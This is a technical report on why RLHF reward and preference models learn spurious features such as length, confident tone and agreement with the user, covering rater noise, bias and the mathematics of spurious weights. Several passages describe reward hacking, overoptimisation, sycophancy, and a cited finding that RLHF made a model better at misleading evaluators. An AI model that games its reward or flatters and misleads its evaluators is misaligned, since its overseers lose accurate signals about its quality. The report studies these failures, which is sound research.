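# Robustness of reward and preference models to spurious correlations in human feedback

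## What are reward models, and what makes a correlation spurious?

A reward model, also called a preference model, is a machine-learning model that gives a piece of text a numerical score predicting how much people would like it. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same request, record which answer they prefer, repeat this many thousands of times, and fit a model to these choices. Developers then use the scores to help train a chat system, pick the best of several draft answers, or compare systems. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

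ChatGPT made RLHF famous, but it is now one of several stages of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it alongside a newer kind of training in which a program checks whether an answer is right, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Many requests don't allow such a check. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where someone has to choose which is better because there is no correct answer to look up.

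People's choices correlate with many properties of a text, some of which don't improve it. If longer answers usually win the comparisons, a model can predict the winners fairly well from length, and a chat system trained on its scores will learn to pad its answers. A *spurious feature* is a property that predicts the recorded choices without making the answer better, while a *causal feature* does make the answer better for the purpose at hand.

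### From a comparison to a score

Each item of training data, a *preference pair*, consists of a prompt (the user's request), two responses, and a label for the response that the rater preferred. Raters often express their preference on a finer scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie option. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary label before training. The label only compares the two responses, so if both are wrong, it marks the less wrong one.

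To get from labels to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it an 88% chance. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. The data can therefore determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. A score of 3 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 5 on another.

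The scoring function itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer on top. The model reads the prompt and the response, and the extra layer turns its internal state at the last token (the last word or word fragment) into one number. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by a point, and 1.31 when it trails by a point. Any property that helps to separate chosen from rejected responses brings the loss down. The rater's reasons appear nowhere in the formula.

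### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the *policy*) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Left to itself this would pull the policy a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

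The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The coefficient β controls how strongly that movement is penalized. The exact solution makes each response's probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), so a small scoring error can have a large effect when β is small. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set β at 0.02 in one experiment. At that value, if one response scores 0.1 above another, training to the optimum multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 150. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies.

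*Best-of-n* selection needs no further training. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

The last use is evaluation, where the score replaces a human verdict when developers compare systems. For this purpose, a language model with written instructions often replaces the single-number scorer. Lambert reprints the judging prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat systems. The prompt tells the judging model not to let the length of a response influence it, evidently because the designers expected that it would.

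Direct preference optimisation (DPO) appears to avoid the whole problem, since it trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward is still there. Solving the optimum above for r gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x,$$

and the last term cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt meet in a comparison. DPO puts the log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the score. A policy that has become more inclined than its reference model to write long answers therefore holds, in effect, a reward for length, and it got that reward from the same labels.

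### What "spurious" means

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test for whether a model depends on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Let Z be that thing, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else left alone. A predictor f passes if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. For a reward model, this means rewriting a response so that only the suspect feature changes and checking that the score stays the same.

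That is a condition on the model. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) states the matching condition on people, which is that human preferences stay the same when a response's spurious features change and its causal features stay fixed. Yet the paper also says a feature is spurious "not because it cannot influence annotators", and mentions annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses when the content is equal. Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other, because such annotators do change their choice when the length changes. The statements are consistent if "preference" means the choice a person would stand by after reading both responses carefully with the purpose in mind.

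In this report, a feature is spurious if it predicts the recorded labels, but changing it, with everything relevant held fixed, would not change a considered preference. A spurious feature can still cause the rater's click. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes this case in its causal diagram, which has a direct path from length to the human label.

Lamparth and colleagues use a weaker definition that requires no rewriting. It uses a fixed list of measurable features and a fixed set of test responses (the *audit distribution*). A feature is spurious on that distribution if its value doesn't help predict the true reward once the prompt and every other listed feature are known. The definition concerns only correlations among those responses, given that list. Lamparth and colleagues call it the "identifiable shadow" of the causal definition. The two definitions coincide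 only if the responses are varied enough, there are no hidden common causes, and no effects happen to cancel out. The weaker definition still depends on a true reward that nobody observes directly.

### Why comparisons alone cannot settle it

Suppose that in every pair the longer response is also the more thorough one. A reward for length and a reward for thoroughness then predict the same labels, and collecting more pairs of that kind won't distinguish them. Weaker correlations can also reduce accuracy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses are rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and relabelled it using a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two features in the training data from 0 to 0.9; in the original dataset it is 0.63.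 As the correlation rose, accuracy on new pairs resembling the training data fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation was reversed, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, with 50% being chance. Both features contributed to the known reward and the labels followed it, so the problem was entirely in working out how much each feature contributed.

Spurious correlations can also depend on who writes the prompts. In another of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon, while lay users ask about other things. A model that pools the labels may learn that jargon is good on medical questions, when in fact the preference comes from the experts who ask them.

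Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want developers to vary features deliberately instead of using whatever pairs they get. That would help with both of these problems, but even a perfect experiment on length would show only whether length influences raters, not whether it should. Veitch and colleagues leave the second question to the analyst as a "problem-specific judgement". That judgement requires information from outside the labels, such as a statement of what the answers are for or an expert's check.

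The experiment is also hard to carry out. Wang and colleagues note that it is difficult to shorten a response from length 100 to length 50 without changing anything else. They instead require the learned reward to be statistically independent of length, a condition that any model with the invariance they want must satisfy. Veitch and colleagues prove that satisfying this type of condition does not guarantee invariance. They also show that the right independence condition depends on how the data arose, and that enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information.

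### Hard cases

**Length.** A user who asks for a two-sentence summary needs a short answer, and one who asks for a full tutorial on setting up a web server needs a long one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar model a similar contrast by giving each type of task its own ideal degree of conciseness, higher for summaries than for creative writing. A reward for length is spurious when it applies whatever the request. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, treat attributes as causal if they depend on the question and the answer together, and as spurious if they depend on the answer alone. Being four hundred words long is therefore a spurious attribute, while being the right length for the request is a causal one. This distinction works well as a rule of thumb but is too strict as a definition, because a reader doesn't need the question to see that an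 answer contradicts itself. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a clear spurious correlation in mathematics, where the reward changes with the length of a solution while its quality stays the same.

Removing the numbers and line breaks from a list of installation instructions leaves the words unchanged, but readers may lose their place. The formatting improves the answer by making it easier to follow, so changing it also changes something relevant. Formatting counts as spurious if the list of features includes ease of reading, because it then has no further effect of its own, and as relevant if ease of reading is left out. Lamparth and colleagues face the same problem with length. They treat it as partly informative because it contributes to comprehensiveness, and their observational definition will generally class it as relevant.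 This choice is cautious, but a test based on that definition can miss a policy's drift towards longer answers.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear: the user reveals a belief or a wish, the response moves towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny, calibration or completeness. Courtesy alone doesn't meet the third condition, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) likewise treats politeness as something that can resemble sycophancy while doing good. Gentle wording is part of what makes a reply to a bereaved customer good. But if a reward model ranks a gentle false answer above a curt true one, it is giving a relevant feature too much weight. The definition separates relevant features from irrelevant ones, but doesn't specify how much weight a relevant feature should have.

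*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, where the claim is true. Its example is 18 − 12, with a user who believes the answer is 5. If the user believes it is 6, the correct answer also agrees with the user, so rewriting the response can't separate correctness from agreement. A test can instead keep two bare answers, "6" and "5", and vary what the user claims in the prompt. The gap between the two answers' scores should be the same whether the user said 6, said 5 or said nothing. The test compares gaps because raw scores on different prompts are not comparable. Its results are harder to interpret with fuller answers, because a good reply to a mistaken user also explains the mistake.

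### Noise, bias, overfitting and reward hacking

A chat system may end up too wordy for quite different reasons, and the cures differ as well.

*Random label noise* consists of errors that follow no pattern, such as a slip of the mouse or a random choice between two nearly identical answers. These errors pull the predicted probabilities towards one half, which shrinks the gaps between scores. But they don't favour any feature, and with enough labels the model still learns the right ordering.

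Collecting more data does not remove *systematic rater bias*. Raters who tend to prefer the longer of two equally good answers will do the same in the next hundred thousand comparisons, so the extra data only makes the estimate of their bias more precise. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified form of DPO, in which the weight on spurious features persists even with unlimited data.

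*Overfitting* happens when a reward model learns patterns that hold only by chance in its training pairs. For example, the longer answer might have won all eleven comparisons about tax law. The model's accuracy then rises on those pairs and falls on new ones. More data helps, and so does less repetition, which is why most developers make only one pass through the data, according to Lambert. Testing on new pairs reveals overfitting, but if the same raters labelled them, it won't reveal rater bias, because a model that has learned the bias will do well on them.

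*Reward hacking* happens when a policy is trained against a finished reward model. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike any that the raters compared, and some of these score highly without being good. The policy may exploit a bias of the raters or a numerical quirk, such as a rare token that raises the score when repeated. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting because the policy does improve on the measure it trains against, but the measure is imperfect. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. This can happen even with a reward model that ranked ordinary responses without visible fault in testing, because the responses that cause the problem did not exist yet.

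## How noisy are human judgements, and which errors are systematic?

People who compare chatbot answers often disagree with one another, and they often change their own choice when they see the same pair again a few days later. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which hired raters chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies, the raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers on 63% of comparisons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave pairs from the same dataset to 50 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

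*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often raters repeated their own judgements. Participants chose queries from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two answers to each, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants rejudged a total of 75 pairs without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Because the sample is small, the overall figure has a sampling error of at least ten percentage points either way.

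Self-agreement limits how well any reward model can do on a test. Suppose a person has a settled preference about each pair, and each choice matches it with probability q, independently of the other choice. The two choices then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. A reward model that knew every settled preference would therefore match only about 80% of single labels. (This ignores people who moved to a tie the second time, which the study counted as disagreement.) The study's own reward model predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, which sounds mediocre until one notices that the raters repeated only 73.9% of theirs.

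Averages over many raters are much steadier than individual judgements. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had raters compare ways of placing adverts in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The halves agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when the adverts were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't. This suggests that random errors mostly cancel out, but a bias shared by the raters wouldn't lower the reliability. Most preference datasets don't benefit from averaging, because a single person usually labels each pair.

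### When neither answer is better

Some of the instability arises because the two answers hardly differ. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) drew 25 pairs from each of six preference datasets and had three people sort them. Of the 150 prompts, 106 allowed several correct answers, and in 26 pairs the responses were paraphrases of each other. In their example, the two answers to a question about the best season of the year are "Fall" and "Autumn", so a rater who has to pick one can't do so on quality.

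If raters choose at random between two equally good or equally bad answers, the labels are noise. More often, they probably choose by something easy to notice, such as which answer is longer or which they read first. When raters share such a habit, it affects equal pairs most, because there is no difference in quality to counteract it. Suppose raters' preference for length is worth 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The longer of two equal answers will then win 60% of the time instead of 50%. If the shorter answer is better by three points on that scale, the longer one will win 7% of the time instead of 5%.

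Forcing a choice creates many such labels. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the same", and did so in 148 of 821 judgements, even though the researchers had deliberately picked pairs with substantial differences. A scale with no tie option would have recorded each of those answers as a preference. A model trained on forced choices can learn to predict a clear preference between equally good responses. The reward model that Padmakumar and colleagues tested, a small one by present standards, gave one of two paraphrases roughly a 70% chance of winning. For prompts with several correct answers, its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with estimates of what ten people would choose, compared with 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer.

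Raters also seem to be only weakly committed to many of their choices. Wu asked participants to pick the better of two answers and then explain their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. Real annotation work doesn't swap answers, and some of the explanations still fitted the original choice, so this doesn't prove that the first choices were careless. But it does mean that a fluent written explanation is poor evidence that the rater thought about the label.

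### Inconsistent raters and harm labels

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers worry about how to combine ratings before checking that the ratings express preferences. They borrow two ideas from the behavioural sciences. A *non-attitude* is a reply from someone who has no opinion but answers because a researcher asked. A *constructed preference* is assembled on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording produces a different answer.

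They look for both in two datasets of numerical ratings. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, to study disagreement about harm. It has no replies to compare; instead, the same 100 people rate each of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful).

In 44 cases from PRISM, one rater scored exactly the same reply at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues class 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, but acknowledge that this is a matter of interpretation. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the count doesn't show how common such swings are. They also report that scores differed by 15 points or more in 19.9%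 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM, but fewer than half of those 136 discrepancies involved the identical reply, and some of the rest may have deserved different scores.

For PluriHarms they examined three pairs of requests that they judged to be equivalent except for the wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. Two of these pairs show the difference between noise and bias rather well. On a question about reverse-engineering software for security research, 22.2% of raters moved by more than 30 points, but they moved in both directions and the average changed by only 1.1. On a request to manipulate a nuclear reactor, 24.2% moved that far, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. (One could argue that the two reactor requests aren't quite equivalent, since only one of them speaks of ignoring alarms. A single researcher made that call.)

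The paper's best-known figures come from a different measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater a and each theme t with at least five requests, they then computed

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance in random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}.$$

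A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random requests. A low ratio means the rater gives similar scores to requests on the same theme. Most raters had ratios below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio and compared the halves.

According to the abstract, removing the inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The details support smaller effects:

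| | Abstract | Body and appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | Moves by over 13 points after filtering | The more consistent half rates requests 13.19 points higher than the other half |
| Majority label | Flips for 18.6% of prompts | Flips for 17 prompts with only the consistent half, and for 11 with only the inconsistent half |

If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters and labelled a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the labels of 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%, and keeping only the inconsistent raters flipped 11. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to add these two counts (28 of 150), because 17 flips would be 18.7% only if there were about 91 requests in total. For the effect of removing inconsistent raters,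 11.3% is the better-supported figure, but even that comes from a dataset with many borderline cases. Li and colleagues aimed to put 64% of the requests in the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small shift in scores can change the majority label.

A deeper problem is that the measure compares ratings of *different* requests. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe requests, and a rater who tells them apart will have a higher variance within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves hold that a question about self-injury deserves a lower harm score when the person asks in order to avoid the risks. A rater who follows that advice will look less consistent than one who marks the whole topic as dangerous. The "inconsistent" raters were also more lenient (the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65), possibly because they judged the specific request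 rather than the topic.

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that richer statistical models can absorb noisy raters, for instance by giving each rater separate parameters. They argue that the errors lean towards leniency, which standard noise models handle badly. A separate leniency term for each rater could easily represent that lean, but it couldn't show whether the lenient raters are wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues note that filtering or down-weighting these raters has not yet been tested as a way to improve a reward model.

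### Errors that point in one direction

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), the classic study of raters who favour agreement, found that a reply's agreement with the user's views helped predict which reply raters chose in Anthropic's preference data. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a well-written endorsement of a misconception to a correct answer. Lambert traces sycophancy to the raters and notes that labelling criteria often don't cover it. He also reports that the AI researcher John Schulman asked whether the person who wrote the prompt should rate the replies. Someone who has just stated a belief has a stake in hearing it confirmed, but a stranger, who has no such stake, has to guess what the user wanted.

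Replacing human judges with language models doesn't obviously help. Wu ran a similar exercise with fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each model chose a response, and the experimenter then pressured it to switch. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched in 91.4% of trials.

Raters also mistake a confident manner for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive a text sounded, which changed how many factual errors people perceived in it. Checking a fact takes longer than noticing tone. One of Wu's participants had chosen a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant defended the rival reply, which stated that Lucifer *is* a planet, as "specific and accurate".

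Training can make rater errors worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made a model better at convincing time-pressed evaluators that its answers were right, without making it better at the task. Unlike a fixed bias in a dataset, these errors can change during training, because the policy changes the answers raters see, and a rater who was reliable on earlier answers may not be reliable on later ones.

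The interface also affects judgements. Wu cites evidence that simple changes in wording or display shift raters' preferences. Lambert mentions *prefix bias*, where the opening of a reply counts for too much, and adds that users can take a model for less intelligent if it replies too fast. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, test whether this malleability can be used to bring people's stated preferences closer to the formula that developers assume. This could make the labels easier to fit, but would make them more correct only if the formula describes what people ought to care about.

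The choice of raters also affects ratings, though the measured effect is modest. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Li and colleagues found that such traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, compared with 27.3% for features of the requests. A different pool of raters would therefore change some borderline labels, but it probably wouldn't be more consistent, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that rater traits explained little or none of the variation in their inconsistency measure.

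### Disagreement that is not error

Many researchers object to treating disagreement between annotators as a defect. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that labels can differ because two views are both plausible, and that developers lose information when they reduce those labels to one. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined samples of contested comparisons from two datasets and found that people disagreed because they wanted different amounts of detail or different formatting, had different tastes, or held different views on whether the model should have refused.

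If the differences are real, pooling the labels can harm users even when every label is sincere. Suppose that 60% of users prefer answer A by three points on the Bradley–Terry scale and 40% prefer answer B by ten. On average, users are better off with B. Yet A wins 57% of the comparisons, because the logistic curve flattens out and a ten-point preference produces labels only slightly more consistent than a three-point one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with the steepness of the curve. The later *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses a version of RLHF that clips the reward, and describes RLHF in its subtitle as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

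Distinguishing differences in taste from errors requires repeated judgements. If people judge the same pairs twice and agree with themselves more than with each other, part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between them. The figures at the start of this section are consistent with this (68% agreement with themselves, 56% to 63% with others), but they come from different tasks, so one can't be subtracted from the other. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) offers indirect support from a related task, in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators could choose several labels, but 83% of responses contained only one. Most of the variation was between people who each gave a clear answer, though they might answer differently if asked again later.

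Another test is whether knowing who the rater is helps predict their ratings, which it shouldn't if differences between raters are pure noise. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings significantly better when tailored to individual raters. Some of that gain could come from learning that some raters give higher numbers than others, which needn't reflect a difference in values.

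Neither test can distinguish a real preference from a stable bias. A rater who always picks the longer answer will be consistent and easy to predict. So will each of two raters who interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or comparisons across groups to detect such differences. For factual questions, an answer key can show which raters are wrong. Where there is no key, researchers can show raters two versions of an answer that differ only in length or tone, point out the difference, and ask whether they stand by their choice. Repeating a few items costs less than these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that re-rating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job.

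## Why does training on these judgements reward irrelevant features?

Reward models learn to favour long answers through ordinary curve-fitting. Moya and colleagues trace the process in a simplified setting, where a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. They derive a formula for the weight an irrelevant feature receives and prove that this weight is hardly ever zero. The formula is very useful. The theorem is correct but easy to over-interpret, because it describes a zero weight as a rare coincidence, even though good labels would produce one every time.

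### From feature differences to weights

Describe each response by a list of numbers φ(x, y), some of them causal features (accuracy, say) and some spurious (length, say). For every preference pair, subtract the loser's features from the winner's:

$$\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l).$$

Two summaries of these differences then determine almost everything:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}].$$

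The mean μ is the average amount by which winners exceed losers on each feature, so its length entry is positive if winners are longer on average. The second-moment matrix Σ gives the typical size of the feature differences and how strongly they are associated. Its off-diagonal entry for length and accuracy is positive if the longer of two answers tends to be more accurate. The labels affect μ but not Σ, because swapping winner and loser reverses the sign of Δφ, and the two minus signs cancel in the product ΔφΔφᵀ.

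The analysis is for DPO, whose loss on one pair is −log σ(β θ̃ᵀΔφ), where θ̃ is the change in the weights from the reference policy. This is logistic regression on feature differences. With β = 1 and a reference of zero it is also the loss of an ordinary reward model, so the results carry over. Averaged over the data, the gradient is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(1-\sigma(\beta\tilde\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi\big].$$

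The inner bracket is the probability the model currently gives to the losing response, so pairs the model gets wrong have more influence. At the start, θ̃ is zero and the bracket is one half for every pair, so the gradient is −(β/2)μ. The first step therefore changes each weight in proportion to its mean difference. If winners are longer on average, for whatever reason, length immediately gets a positive weight.

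Later steps can correct this. As long as the margins βθ̃ᵀΔφ stay small, a straight line approximates the bracket well, and the gradient becomes −(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ̃. Training comes to rest where this is zero:

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

The straight line is off by less than 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1. Outside that range it becomes unreliable, and the formula tends to understate the weights.

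### Two channels that can cancel

Take one causal feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, length. Let β = 1, let both second moments be 1, and let the cross-moment be 0.5. Suppose winners are ahead by 0.4 on accuracy and 0.3 on length. The equations are then

$$\theta_c + 0.5\,\theta_s = 0.8, \qquad 0.5\,\theta_c + \theta_s = 0.6,$$

and the solution is about 0.67 for accuracy and 0.27 for length. Under this reward, one extra unit of length makes up for 0.4 units of lost accuracy.

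Moya and colleagues divide the spurious weight into two parts. *Mean spurious bias* comes from the winners' average lead on the spurious feature, and contributes 0.80 in this example. *Correlation leakage* comes from the correlation between the spurious and causal features, and contributes −0.53. They describe leakage as weight intended for causal features ending up on spurious ones, but here the correlation between length and accuracy reduces the weight on length. The total is 0.27, whereas the same lead of 0.3 would give length a weight of 0.6 if there were no correlation.

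The minus sign makes more sense after some rearranging. For one feature of each kind, the same equations give

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - (\Sigma_{sc}/\Sigma_{cc})\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}^2/\Sigma_{cc}}.$$

The numerator is the winners' extra length beyond what their accuracy predicts. Accurate answers tend to be longer, so winners with a lead of 0.4 on accuracy should be 0.2 longer even if no rater cares about length. In the example they are 0.3 longer, and the unexplained 0.1 produces the weight of 0.27. If winners and losers were equally long on average, the weight would be −0.53. The reward would then penalise length, because the more accurate winners would be longer unless something counted against long answers.

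### The zero case

If the winners' lead on length is exactly 0.2, the weights become 0.8 for accuracy and zero for length, even though the data contain both a mean bias and a correlation.

The theorem allows for this because it states that the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero if either the spurious mean or the cross-moment is non-zero. According to a footnote, the exceptions form a set of measure zero. If someone drew the lead on length at random from a continuous range, the probability of getting exactly 0.2 would be zero.

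In real data, however, the labelling process ties the spurious mean to everything else. Suppose raters' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model on the causal features alone, and the reward model observes all of those features. A reward model that gives the causal features the raters' own weights and gives length zero weight then predicts the correct probability for every pair. The gradient averages the prediction errors multiplied by the feature differences, so it is zero. When Σ is invertible, the logistic loss is strictly convex, so this is the only optimum. This argument uses the full loss rather than the straight-line approximation.

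In the example, such labels would produce a lead on length of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if the average length difference rises in proportion to the accuracy difference, as it does for normally distributed features. Good labelling therefore usually produces the measure-zero exception.

In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post on the same work, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) summarise the finding by saying that DPO and RLHF make AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with unlimited data and "no misspecified preference data". The case where the spurious mean is zero is a counterexample. Moya and colleagues correctly note that their theory depends only on the statistics of feature differences and doesn't require Bradley–Terry raters, but leaving out the labelling process also allows the spurious mean to take any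 value.

### What has to go wrong

An irrelevant feature gets a lasting weight only if one of the conditions for a zero weight fails. Most obviously, raters may respond to the feature itself. If they prefer longer responses, the winners' lead on length exceeds 0.2, and training correctly recovers that preference.

A subtler failure occurs when the model measures quality poorly. Suppose raters judge accuracy perfectly and ignore length, so that the true lead on accuracy is 0.4 and the lead on length is 0.2. But the model observes accuracy only through a noisy proxy whose correlation with accuracy is 0.8. The proxy's mean is then 0.32 and its cross-moment with length is 0.4, so the formula gives the proxy a weight of 0.57 and length a weight of 0.17. Length gets this weight because it provides evidence about the accuracy that the proxy misses, and using it improves predictions for pairs like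 those in training.

Misspecification has a similar effect. If quality depends on interactions between features but the model can only add up their separate effects, it will give some weight to any feature that happens to correlate with the omitted interactions.

Stopping training early can also leave some weight on length. In the zero case with a lead of 0.2, the first step gives length half as much weight as accuracy. Under the linearised dynamics, the weight on length rises to about 0.15 by the time the weight on accuracy reaches 0.49, then falls back to zero as the weight on accuracy approaches 0.8. Training usually makes a single pass through the data, so it could well stop before the weight on length returns to zero. Finally, a small dataset produces non-zero weights by chance, and this form of spurious learning overlaps with memorisation.

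The appendix of Moya and colleagues contains several simulations, and most of them involve one of these failures:

| Simulation | Source of the spurious feature | Why it gets weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no labelling rule | Random differences with a non-zero mean | The researchers set the mean directly |
| Linear, labels use all features | Independent of the causal features | Simulated raters respond to it |
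| Linear, labels use causal features only | Correlated with the causal features | Its weight rises early, then drifts down |
| Five-item reward | Always changes together with one causal feature | The data can't separate the two |
| Neural network | A noisy function of hidden quality | The causal features are noisy too |
| Hotel comparisons | Computed from the hotel's true quality | It offers an easy reading of quality |

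The third simulation comes closest to the zero case. After 15,000 training steps, the spurious weights are still larger than the formulas predict. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins that have grown too large for the linear approximation. But the weights rose early and fell later, which would also be expected if they were still falling toward zero when training stopped.

In the five-item simulation, the labels depend only on causal features, one of which has a true weight of 0.1. Whenever that feature differs between two items, the spurious feature differs by the same amount, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If the two weights start equal, gradient descent updates them identically, and each would end up at 0.05. The theorem doesn't cover this case because Σ isn't invertible.

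The neural-network simulation makes a model unusually likely to use the spurious features. The listed settings give the shortcut input a coefficient of 6 on quality and noise of 0.15, while each causal feature has noise of 1. This suggests that the shortcut measured quality far more precisely than the causal features did, in which case any competent learner would rely on it.

Another experiment is hard to reconcile with the argument above. Its labels depend only on the causal features, and the spurious correlation is 0.75, yet accuracy settles just below chance when the spurious features change sign. With up to 50,000 pairs and fully visible causal features, the spurious weight should have been close to zero, so flipping their sign should have made little difference. Something else in the set-up seems to be responsible, perhaps that the spurious features follow the label itself, but the paper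 leaves such details to its released code.

The first two failures seem the most likely in real chat data. Raters do respond to things like a confident tone, and a reward model has to judge from text alone whether a claim about tax law is true. Better raters would fix the first failure but not the second, because a model that can't recognise accuracy would still put some weight on length even if the raters were perfect.

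### Random mistakes leave the ratio alone

One might expect careless labelling to make all this worse. Suppose that each label flips with probability e, independently of everything else. A flip changes Δφ to −Δφ, so the mean becomes (1 − e)μ − eμ = (1 − 2e)μ, while Σ stays the same. The solution is then

$$\tilde\theta_e = (1-2e)\,\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

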